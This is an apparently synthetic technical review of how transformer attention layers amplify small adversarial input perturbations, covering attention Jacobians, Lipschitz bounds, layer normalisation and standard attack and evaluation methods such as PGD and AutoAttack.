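# Why attention layers amplify small input perturbations, and whether bounded or interpretable attention restores robustness

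## Attention, small perturbations and how sensitivity is measured

A transformer is a neural network that splits its input into tokens (word pieces, or small squares of an image), represents each token as a vector, and lets the tokens exchange information through attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, and the design now underlies most language models and many image classifiers. Like other neural networks, a transformer can change its answer when the input is altered too slightly for a person to notice. In *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, a tutorial on provable defences, Delattre and Cao (2025) attribute most of the instability of transformers to attention. Testing that claim requires knowing what attention computes, what counts as a small change, and how to measure sensitivity.

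### One attention head and the transformer around it

Write $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for the token vectors that enter a layer. One attention head has three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and multiplies every token by each of them to get a query $q_i = x_iW_Q$, a key $k_i = x_iW_K$ and a value $v_i = x_iW_V$. Queries and keys serve only for matching; the values carry the content that the head passes on. The head then takes three steps:

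$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l}e^{s_{il}}},\qquad y_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j .$$

The score $s_{ij}$ determines how strongly token $i$ attends to token $j$. The softmax function turns the scores of token $i$ into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one, and the output $y_i$ is the average of the values under these weights. If the queries, keys and values are stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the outputs are the rows of $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$.

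Suppose a token attends to two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first score falls to 1, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and the output moves by 0.15 times the difference between the two values. If the scores had been 20 and 0, the same drop of 1 would have changed the weights by less than one part in a hundred million. Scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, to keep them out of that flat region of the softmax. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that the dot product of two vectors with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1 has variance $d_k$, so keys with many entries would produce large scores and extremely small softmax gradients.

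A transformer layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, then joins their outputs and multiplies them by one more matrix. The original transformer had 8 heads with keys of length 64, for token vectors of length 512. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, so attention is the only place where tokens influence one another. Residual connections around the attention and feed-forward blocks add each block's input to its output, and layer normalisation rescales every token vector to a standard mean and spread. The original transformer normalises after the addition, but many later ones normalise before each block.

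In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the Transformer design to images almost unchanged. Their Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts an image of $H\times W$ pixels into squares of $P\times P$, which gives $N=HW/P^2$ patches, or 196 for a 224 × 224 image and 16 × 16 patches. It flattens each patch into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also adds a "class token" to the sequence, and the classifier uses only the final state of that token. The step from pixels to tokens is linear, so a small change in the pixels produces a proportionate change in the tokens that enter the first layer.

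### What an attacker may change

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model fail. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried, in every network. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, yet a network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

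*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that small input perturbations can cause large output changes even in a linear model, without attention or depth. If a linear function has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by $\epsilon m n$. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, so with weights of magnitude 0.01 and shifts of 4/255, the output rises by about 24. Shifts of the same size but random sign would typically change it by about 0.06.

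A claim of robustness therefore needs a stated limit on the perturbation. For images, the usual limit caps the change to each colour value. Eight-bit images store these values in whole steps from 0 to 255, so a limit of 4/255 lets the attacker move each one by up to four steps. This is called an $\ell_\infty$ limit, while an $\ell_2$ limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. Shifting every colour value in a 224 × 224 image by 4/255 stays within the $\ell_\infty$ limit but has a Euclidean length of about 6.

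An attack under a per-pixel limit changes every token of a ViT slightly. A patch attack instead lets the attacker set any pixel values within a small region, as if placing a sticker on the scene. A 16 × 16 region covers about half a percent of a 224 × 224 image. If it lines up with the ViT's grid, the attacker can fully control one token's pixels without changing the others.

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, because a language model looks up each token's vector in a fixed table. Swapping a word for a synonym replaces one vector with another that may be far away. Delattre and Cao include insertions, deletions, synonym swaps and paraphrases among the possible attacks, and limit the number of edits or the change in meaning instead of using $\epsilon$. A defence against one of these threats may not work against another, and a proof about tiny continuous changes covers a word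 swap only if it holds for changes as large as the distance between the two words' vectors.

### Attacks, and training against them

Most attacks assume that the attacker knows the model's weights (a white-box attack) and can compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the input. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model is, so the gradient points towards the changes that hurt most. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, shifting every pixel by the full allowance in the direction of the gradient's sign:

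$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving any pixel outside the limit back within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start the search from a random point within the limit. The extra steps make the attack stronger. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, one of their networks, trained to resist attack, had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM but 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD with the same limit of 8/255.

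PGD requires choosing a step size and a loss, and a poor choice can make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed those choices with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses no gradients. When they ran AutoAttack on over 50 published models, accuracy was below the reported figure for all but two, and more than 10% below it for 13. The public leaderboard RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard test and by 2022 listed more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed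 Attack Ensembles* (2022).

The same attacks serve for defence. In adversarial training the model learns from perturbed inputs in place of clean ones, or alongside them. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a contest between two optimisations,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

in which the inner one looks for the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ of each training example and the outer one adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss there. PGD stands in for the inner maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. The quality of that stand-in decides a good deal: with a large $\epsilon$, networks that they trained on FGSM examples learned to handle FGSM and had no resistance to PGD. Adversarial training costs clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed inputs) and a lot of computation, but it is the yardstick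 for any new attention design that promises robustness.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

A gradient-based attack can fail because no harmful perturbation exists within the limit or because the gradient is useless for finding one. In the second case, called gradient masking, a harmful perturbation still exists, and an attacker could find it with another search method.

Croce and Hein show that PGD can fail against a classifier simply because its logits are large. A classifier computes one logit per class and picks the largest. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes no decisions, but the final softmax then gives the chosen class a probability of almost exactly 1 and the others almost exactly 0. The usual loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. Its gradient is a sum with one term per class, scaled by $1-p_y$ for the correct class and by the class's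 own probability for each wrong class. When the model is right, all of these factors are close to zero, and the whole gradient rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. PGD failed against it until they divided the logits by a constant. Attention also contains a softmax with the same flat regions, so an attention layer with very large scores could plausibly pass a PGD test only because its gradient vanishes.

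In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were broken, randomised, vanishing or exploding. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part. When a defence contained a step with no usable derivative, they kept that step in the forward pass and used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. When a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many draws. They also listed signs that a robustness result may be unreliable: one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, attacks without gradient access that beat attacks with it, random search that succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail, and accuracy that stays above zero however large the allowed perturbation.

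An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence under test. Even a sincere attempt at one may be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they examined, although the inventors of nearly all of them had already run adaptive tests. One defence kept only the $k$ largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero, which makes the output jump under tiny input changes and so deliberately destroys the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. This is consistent with Croce and Hein's presentation of AutoAttack as a minimum test. Any measured robust accuracy (accuracy under a stated attack of a stated size) is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a better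 attack may lower it.

### Lipschitz constants

The way out of this contest is to prove something about the function that the model computes, whatever the attack. The usual tool is the Lipschitz constant. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey of the subject, give the standard definition: a function $f$ has global Lipschitz constant $L$ if $L$ is the smallest number for which

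$$\|f(u)-f(v)\|\le L\,\|u-v\|\quad\text{for all inputs } u \text{ and } v.$$

(The letter $L$ is also the customary one for the loss; from here on it means the constant.)

The function $f(x)=x^2$ has no finite global Lipschitz constant, because the ratio of output change to input change between $u$ and $v$ is $|u+v|$, which grows without limit. If inputs must stay between −3 and 3, the constant is 6. The local Lipschitz constant is the same ratio for very small changes around one input. For $x^2$ it equals the size of the slope, $|2x|$, which is 2 at $x=1$ and 200 at $x=100$. Standard dot-product attention likewise has a finite constant on any bounded set of inputs but, as Luo and colleagues note, no finite global constant.

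For a layer with many inputs and outputs, the slope is replaced by the Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$. A small input change $\delta$ moves the output by roughly $J(x)\delta$. The spectral norm of $J(x)$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector, and it equals the local Lipschitz constant at $x$. For example, if $J$ is a 2 × 2 matrix with 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a change along the first axis triples, a change along the second shrinks tenfold, and the spectral norm is 3. An attacker can search for the few directions that are stretched a lot, which a random change in thousands of dimensions mostly misses.

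The slope at a point describes only vanishingly small changes. Moving $x$ from 1 to 1.5 raises $x^2$ by 1.25, more than the 1.0 that the slope at 1 predicts. The largest slope between 0.5 and 1.5 is 3, so moving $x$ by up to 0.5 from 1 changes $x^2$ by at most 1.5. Guarantees for perturbations of a real size need a bound on the slope over a whole ball around the input, and many papers use "local Lipschitz constant" for that quantity too. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that such a bound can rule out every adversarial example within the ball, even when the global constant is enormous.

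If the model has Lipschitz constant $L$, a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ moves the logits by at most $L\epsilon$, so a low constant limits the damage. If the top logit leads the next by a margin $M$, the prediction cannot change while $\epsilon$ is below $M/(\sqrt2 L)$. This bound is one way to obtain a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction is proved not to change.

A large Lipschitz constant does not prove that a model is easy to attack. Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds of between 2.75 and 11 on the constants of eight layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The product of these bounds is about 790,000, but the researchers warned that large bounds do not establish that adversarial examples exist. Multiplying the bounds assumes that each layer's worst direction feeds into the next layer's worst direction, which need not happen. *Limitations of the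 Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) gives a simple example: the function $|x|$ has constant 1, but the layer-by-layer bound for a small network that computes it is 2. Even an exact constant may not reflect sensitivity near real inputs, since the steepest point may be far from any of them. Robustness depends as much on the margin as on the constant. Multiplying a model's logits by 1,000 raises both its Lipschitz constant and its margins a thousandfold, so every input is exactly as easy to attack as before.

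## How a small input change grows inside an attention layer

The spectral norm of an attention head's Jacobian is the most that the head can amplify a very small input change. Deriving the Jacobian takes only the product rule and shows which parts of the computation can make this norm large.

### The Jacobian and its three terms

It helps to merge the query and key matrices into one, $A=W_QW_K^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$, so that the score becomes $s_{ij}=x_iAx_j^\top$. Now shift every token $x_j$ by a small vector $\delta_j$. To first order, the scores change by

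$$ds_{ij}=\delta_iAx_j^\top+x_iA\delta_j^\top .$$

The first part comes from the new query of token $i$, the second from the new key of token $j$. Softmax converts these into changes of the attention weights,

$$da_{ij}=a_{ij}\Big(ds_{ij}-\sum_l a_{il}\,ds_{il}\Big),$$

so a weight grows only if its score rises by more than the weighted average. The output $y_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$ then moves both because the values have changed and because the weights have:

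$$dy_i=\underbrace{\sum_j a_{ij}\,\delta_jW_V}_{\text{value}}+\underbrace{\sum_j a_{ij}\,(x_iA\delta_j^\top)(v_j-y_i)}_{\text{key}}+\underbrace{\sum_j a_{ij}\,(\delta_iAx_j^\top)(v_j-y_i)}_{\text{query}} .$$

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih derived this Jacobian in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021), and Castin, Ablin and Peyré wrote it as the same three terms in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2024).

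The value term gives the change in output when the values change and the attention weights stay fixed. The key and query terms, which together make up the score route, give the effect of changing the weights with the values fixed. They include the factor $v_j-y_i$ because shifting weight towards token $j$ changes the output only if the token's value differs from the current output. If all tokens are identical, the score route contributes nothing, and Castin and colleagues note that the local Lipschitz constant is then exactly 1 when $W_V$ is the identity.

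A token's query affects only that token's own output, while its key and value affect the output of every token that attends to it.

### One token can move many outputs

With the attention weights held fixed, a head is linear in its input. Let $X$ be the matrix with the tokens as rows and $P$ the $N\times N$ matrix of attention weights. The outputs are $PXW_V$, so the value term amplifies a change by at most $\|P\|\,\|W_V\|$ (for matrices, $\|\cdot\|$ here always means the spectral norm). Each row of $P$ sums to one, so before multiplication by $W_V$, no output can move further than the token that moved most. The combined change across all tokens can still grow, because one token may contribute to many outputs.

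Suppose all $N$ tokens put all their attention weight on token 1, and $W_V$ is the identity. Moving token 1 by 0.01 then moves every output by 0.01, so the combined shift has Euclidean length $0.01\sqrt N$. With 196 tokens, that is 14 times the original change. If every token spreads its attention evenly instead, the same move shifts each output by 0.01/196, and the combined shift is 14 times smaller than the original change. With even attention, moving all the tokens by the same amount in the same direction still produces a combined shift no larger than the input change.

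Between these extremes, $\|P\|$ depends on how much attention the most attended token receives. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) bounds $\|P\|$ by the square root of the largest column sum of $P$, which is the total attention that token receives from all tokens. If it receives a quarter of the attention from each of 196 tokens, the column sum is 49 and $\|P\|$ is at most 7.

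The factor $\sqrt N$ comes from counting outputs, some of which may not affect the prediction. In the last layer of a ViT classifier, only the class token's output does. In earlier layers, every shifted output enters the next layer.

### Softmax shrinks changes

Despite its exponential, softmax is the one step that never amplifies a small change, so it doesn't explain the rest of the amplification. If $a$ is the row of weights it returns, the Jacobian of softmax is $\mathrm{diag}(a)-a^\top a$. The diagonal entry in row $j$ is $a_j(1-a_j)$, and the other entries in the row are negative, with absolute values that sum to the same amount. The absolute values in the whole row therefore sum to $2a_j(1-a_j)$, which is at most 1/2. The spectral norm of a symmetric matrix can't exceed the largest such sum, so softmax at least halves any small change in the scores.

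Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the Lipschitz constant of softmax is exactly 1/2 in every $\ell_p$ norm. Many published analyses had assumed a constant of 1, which made their bounds on attention looser than necessary. In the Euclidean norm, softmax comes closest to 1/2 when two tokens share nearly all the weight equally. Raising one of two equal scores by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the weights from 0.50 and 0.50 to about 0.55 and 0.45.

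Trained language models operate near this limit at least occasionally. Nair added small random perturbations to the attention scores that GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B computed for 100 questions from a common-sense test, and recorded the largest ratio of weight change to score change. It was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B. These are maxima over a very large number of softmax rows, so they show that steep rows exist but not how common they are.

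### The score route grows with token size

If softmax halves changes, the growth must come from the steps before and after it. Before softmax, a shift $\delta_i$ in a token changes its scores by $\delta_iAx_j^\top$, which can be as large as $\|\delta_i\|\,\|A\|\,\|x_j\|$. After softmax, the changed weights multiply the values, which are also proportional to the tokens, so token size contributes to the growth twice.

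In a simple example, a token divides its attention equally between two others, the numbers 10 and −10, and all the weight matrices equal 1. Shifting the attending token by 0.01 raises one score by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. Softmax halves these changes, so one attention weight rises by 0.05 and the other falls by 0.05. These weights multiply 10 and −10, so the output moves by 1, which is 100 times the original shift. With tokens at 20 and −20, a sufficiently small shift would grow 400 times.

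The general limit comes from rewriting the query term as $\delta_iAC_iW_V$, where

$$C_i=\sum_j a_{ij}(x_j-\bar x_i)^\top(x_j-\bar x_i),\qquad \bar x_i=\sum_j a_{ij}x_j .$$

The matrix $C_i$ is the covariance of the tokens, weighted by token $i$'s attention to them. Castin and colleagues show that if every token has norm at most $R$, then $\|C_i\|\le R^2$, with equality when the weight splits evenly between two opposite tokens of norm $R$. The query term therefore amplifies a perturbation by at most $R^2\|A\|\,\|W_V\|$, and the example above reaches that limit. A similar argument gives the same bound for the key term's effect on each output. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ makes $A$ smaller, by a factor of 8 for 64-dimensional keys, but training can still make $W_Q$ and $W_K$ larger.

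Large tokens don't always make a head steep, because they also produce large score differences, which make the softmax less sensitive to changes in the scores. Castin and colleagues studied what happens when all the tokens in a sequence grow by the same factor. For almost every sequence, each token's attention weight concentrates exponentially fast on a single token (possibly itself), while the factor from token size grows only quadratically. The amplification through the scores therefore vanishes, leaving only the value term, which amplifies by at most $\|W_V\|\sqrt N$. The exceptions are sequences in which a token's highest score is a tie, including those in which a token gives every other token a score of zero. These sequences have probability zero, but a Lipschitz constant has to cover every input, and the head is also steep at inputs close to them.

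### Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Kim and colleagues used one of these exceptions to prove that dot-product attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Their proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and $W_V=1$, so that $A$ is just a number $\alpha$, which must not be zero. The derivative of an output with respect to its own token is then

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_i}=a_{ii}+\alpha\,a_{ii}\,x_i(x_i-y_i)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_i,$$

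where $\mathrm{Var}_i$ is the variance of the tokens under the weights of token $i$. These are the value, key and query terms again. Now set $x_i=0$. Every score of token $i$ is zero whatever the other tokens are, so all its weights equal $1/N$. The key term vanishes and the derivative becomes $1/N$ plus $\alpha$ times the ordinary variance of the tokens. Spreading the other tokens further apart makes that variance as large as one likes, so no finite number can limit the slope.

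For tokens 0, 10 and −10 with $\alpha=1$, the variance is $2\cdot100/3$ and the slope at the first token is $2\cdot100/3+1/3=67$. Changing the first token from 0 to 0.01 makes its scores 0.0001, 0.1 and −0.1, and moves its output from 0 to about 0.67. For tokens 0, 100 and −100, the slope is 6,667.

The slope is steep only over a short distance. The output is an average of the tokens, so it stays between −10 and 10. Moving the first token to 0.1 moves its output to about 5.8, and moving it to 1 moves the output to just under 10. At that point the token puts 99.99% of its weight on the token at 10, and the slope has fallen from 67 to about 0.009. The unlimited slope therefore means that an arbitrarily small perturbation can flip the output from one value to another if the tokens can be arbitrarily large. It doesn't mean that a perturbation of a fixed size can do unlimited damage to one output.

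The theorem holds for token vectors of any length, for multiple heads and for every $\ell_p$ norm, as long as the weight matrices are not zero. Adding constant biases to the queries and keys does not change this result. As a check, Kim and colleagues searched numerically for inputs that maximise the Jacobian norm of a trained attention layer, and the norm kept rising throughout the search. They proposed replacing the layer with L2 attention, which scores tokens by distance and has a finite Lipschitz constant.

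One could instead keep dot-product attention and restrict its inputs to a bounded set, where its Lipschitz constant is finite. Kim and colleagues objected that this constant depends on the range of inputs and may still be too large to be useful, and that each layer receives a different range, which depends on the parameters of the layers before it.

### How the attention pattern sets the slope

Kim and colleagues' theorem concerns the worst possible input. For a particular input, the steepness depends heavily on how each token distributes its attention, and Yudin and colleagues give a bound that takes this into account:

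$$\|J\|\le\|W_V\|\Big(\|P\|+2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i\kappa_i\Big),\qquad \kappa_i=\big\|\mathrm{diag}(a_i)-a_i^\top a_i\big\| .$$

Here $a_i$ is token $i$'s row of attention weights, and $\kappa_i$ is the slope of the softmax at that row. The term $\|P\|$ accounts for the change that passes through the values, and the other term accounts for the change that passes through the scores. In that second term, the step from tokens to scores contributes $\|X\|\,\|A\|$, the softmax contributes $\kappa_i$, and the step from weights to outputs contributes another $\|X\|$ and the $\|W_V\|$ in front. The factor of 2 appears because the query and the key each contribute such a product.

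They also show that the two largest weights in a row, $a_{(1)}$ and $a_{(2)}$, are enough for a close estimate of $\kappa_i$:

$$\kappa_i\le a_{(1)}\big(1-a_{(1)}+a_{(2)}\big).$$

This is 0 when one token has all the weight, 1/2 when two tokens have half each, and $1/N$ when all $N$ tokens have equal weight. On 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the estimate exceeded the true slope in ViT-L (a large version of ViT) by 3.5% on average. An estimate from the largest weight alone, $2a_{(1)}(1-a_{(1)})$, was 85% too high.

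One-hot attention (all weight on one token) is stable because the top score leads by a wide margin, so a small change in the scores leaves nearly all the weight on that token. Uniform attention is stable against a change in any one score because each token has only $1/N$ of the weight. When two tokens' scores are nearly tied, a small change in either score shifts weight from one token's value to the other's, and the two values may be very different.

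The value route depends on the pattern in a different way. For 196 tokens that all follow the same pattern, the two factors in the bound are:

| Where every token attends | Softmax slope $\kappa_i$ | Value factor $\|P\|$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equally to all tokens | 0.005 | 1 |
| Only to itself | 0 | 1 |
| Only to one token, the same for all | 0 | 14 |
| Half each to two tokens, the same for all | 0.5 | 9.9 |

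Yudin and colleagues suggest that their bound partly explains a stabilising effect of attention sinks, which are tokens that many others attend to heavily. The table supports this only for the score route. Concentrating all attention on one token removes the sensitivity to scores but makes every output depend on that token's value.

Uniform attention protects an output against a change in one key, but not against a change in the query, which can raise half of the scores and lower the other half at once. The steep token in Kim and colleagues' example attends uniformly, with a softmax slope of 1/3, but its own slope is 67. Adding more tokens at 10 and −10 doesn't help, because $\kappa_i$ falls in proportion to $1/N$ while $\|X\|^2$ grows in proportion to $N$.

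For those three tokens the bound is about 134, twice the true spectral norm of 67. It is too large because it allows for a key term as large as the query term, and the key term vanishes at a token of zero. On trained models the bound is also generally well above the true norm. Yudin and colleagues compared it with earlier bounds in every layer and head of ViT-L, on 5,000 ImageNet images, and found it considerably tighter. One of the earlier bounds contains the factor $N(N+1)$, which is 38,612 for 196 tokens.

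A bound that uses the current attention weights holds only while those weights stay roughly the same. In the scalar example, the slope of the first token's output is 0.009 when the token is at 1, where its attention is almost one-hot. Moving the token from 1 to −1 takes it through the steep region around 0 and changes its output from about 10 to about −10, while extrapolating from the slope at 1 would give a change of about 0.02. A guarantee therefore has to use the largest slope over the whole ball. Yudin and colleagues also built a penalty from $\kappa_i$, called JaSMin, to push attention away from near ties during training.

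### Growth with sequence length

Castin and colleagues asked how the sensitivity of attention depends on the number of tokens when none of them is longer than $R$. They proved that

$$\|J\|\le\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4N+1)+N},$$

which for a fixed $R$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt N$. Yudin and colleagues later simplified the bound and lowered its constant:

$$\|J\|\le\|W_V\|\,\sqrt N\,\big(1+2R^2\|A\|\big).$$

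The growth comes from the value and key terms, through which one token can influence $N$ outputs. The query term adds at most $R^2\|A\|\,\|W_V\|$, regardless of sequence length. A nearly identical bound holds for masked attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in most language models.

Castin and colleagues constructed a sequence that reaches the $\sqrt N$ rate, so no better worst-case rate is possible. Suppose $A$ has a negative eigenvalue $-\gamma$ with unit eigenvector $u$. Put one token at $Ru$ and all the others at $-Ru$. Tokens on opposite sides then have a score of $\gamma R^2$ and tokens on the same side a score of $-\gamma R^2$, so $N-1$ tokens attend almost entirely to the lone token. Moving that token moves $N-1$ outputs, as in the value-route example. With $W_V$ equal to the identity, the local Lipschitz constant is at least $\sqrt{N-1}/2$,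 provided that $N\le1+e^{2\gamma R^2}$. A similar construction works for positive eigenvalues. In pretrained BERT (a language model that reads text in both directions) and GPT-2, Castin and colleagues found values of $\gamma R^2$ between roughly 100 and 1,000, so the condition holds for any text of practical length.

The upper and lower bounds on sensitivity grow at the same rate with $N$, but their values are far apart. If $R^2\|A\|$ is 100, the simplified upper bound is about 400 times the lower one. Castin and colleagues also discuss a bound that doesn't depend on $N$, but it contains the factor $e^{2\|A\|R^2}$, which makes it too large to be useful at these values.

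Attention layers are less sensitive on real text than in the worst case. Castin and colleagues computed the spectral norm of the Jacobian of individual attention layers on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a set of news articles. In BERT it grew approximately like $N^{1/4}$, so a passage 16 times as long made the layer about twice as sensitive, where a $\sqrt N$ rate would have made it four times as sensitive. A GPT-2 with random weights followed a similar curve. When they fed the same layers artificial sequences of the kind described above, the growth rate rose to $\sqrt N$. They chose those sequences directly as token vectors inside the network, so it is unclear whether any actual text would produce them. Applying the $N^{1/4}$ rate to the longest inputs of current language models is also an extrapolation, because those inputs can be thousands of times longer than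 100 tokens.

Pretrained GPT-2 was an exception. Its sensitivity could grow faster than $\sqrt N$ because the size of the tokens entering its attention layers changed with the length of the passage. Castin and colleagues traced this change to the vectors that GPT-2 learns for each position and adds to the tokens. Their theorem assumes a fixed $R$, so the exception doesn't contradict it. But a growth rate measured in one model may not carry over to another, even if both use the same attention function.

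### What normalisation limits, and where it is steep

In a real transformer, tokens can't become arbitrarily large before they enter attention, because a normalisation step rescales them. For a token $x$ with $d$ entries, layer normalisation computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=g\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+b,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries, $g$ and $b$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, a simpler version that many recent language models use, leaves out the mean and $b$ and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

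*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, the outputs of both lie on an ellipsoid that depends only on the learned parameters. With layer normalisation, therefore, no token can be longer than $\sqrt d$ times the largest entry of $g$, plus the length of $b$. If all entries of $g$ are 1 and $b$ is zero, every token has length $\sqrt d$. For GPT-2, with $d=768$, this length is 27.7, exactly what Castin and colleagues measured in the version with random weights.

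A normalised attention layer therefore has a fixed $R$, so the bounds of the previous section apply to it. Kim and colleagues' example, with one token at zero and others arbitrarily far away, can't occur. But the bound may still be high. With $R^2\|A\|$ at 100 and 100 tokens, the simplified bound allows an amplification of about 2,000 times $\|W_V\|$. Normalisation also doesn't limit its own parameters. Castin and colleagues point out that RMSNorm followed by attention is equivalent to scaling every token to length 1 and then applying attention with different weight matrices. A larger $g$ has the same effect as larger $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and training can increase any of them. The ellipsoid is also consistent with the behaviour of pretrained GPT-2, since tokens on its long axis are larger than tokens on its short one. Growth faster than $\sqrt N$ must eventually stop, though, because no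 token can be longer than the ellipsoid allows.

The slope of normalisation multiplies the slope of the attention layer that follows it. The tokens $[1,2,3]$ and $[10,20,30]$ have the same normalised version, so a change of 0.1 in the smaller one has the same effect as a change of 1 in the larger. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) shows that the spectral norm of the Jacobian of layer normalisation is at most $\max_j|g_j|/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$. Normalisation shrinks a perturbation before attention acts on it if the token's entries are widely spread, and enlarges it if they are nearly equal.

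Normalisation amplifies small changes most when a token's entries are all equal, as in $[100,100,100]$, however large those entries are. With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ and all entries of $g$ equal to 1, this token normalises to $[0,0,0]$, but $[100.01,100,99.99]$ normalises to about $[1.14,0,-1.14]$, an amplification of about 114. For even smaller changes, the factor approaches $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, or about 316.

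*LipsFormer* (2023), which proposes a redesigned vision transformer, says that layer normalisation is not Lipschitz continuous because its Jacobian becomes infinite as the standard deviation approaches zero. This is true only without $\varepsilon$. Kim and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant is finite with $\varepsilon$, and *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives an upper bound of $d\,\max_j|g_j|/\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is $d$ times as large as the one that follows from Buehlmaier's result. The same distinction applies to RMSNorm, which is steepest at the zero vector. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) shows that RMSNorm with $\varepsilon$ has a finite global Lipschitz constant, but for RMSNorm without $\varepsilon$ the paper has to assume that inputs stay away from zero.

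How much this matters depends on how close tokens come to having no spread in practice. Buehlmaier tested the effect in a very small looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly, with 16 tokens of 32 entries each. Shrinking everything that entered the normalisation to 0.3% of its usual size raised the block's local Lipschitz constant from as low as 0.24 to 981. Throughout, the constant stayed close to 3 divided by the smallest spread of any token. In another test, Buehlmaier shrank only the block's previous output and did not shrink the original input, which the model adds again at every step. The added input kept the spread from collapsing, and the constant levelled off near 4.

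## Whether attacks on transformers exploit attention itself

An attacker can exploit a steep attention layer, but an attack may also succeed through the values or the feed-forward blocks while leaving the attention weights almost unchanged. If steep attention is the main reason transformers are easy to fool, attacks that alter the attention weights should work better than attacks that don't, networks without attention should be harder to fool, and replacing only the attention function should change robustness.

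### What ordinary attacks do to the attention weights

*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) compared the gradient through the attention weights with the gradient through the values in two pretrained image models, ViT and DeiT, a version of ViT that can be trained on ImageNet alone. In the first six layers, the gradient through the weights was typically 3% to 8% as large as the gradient through the values. In the last layer it was 10% to 47% as large. For most of the network, PGD therefore acts mainly through the values, almost as if the attention weights were constant.

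These figures are medians over tokens and heads, so they are compatible with very steep slopes at some tokens.

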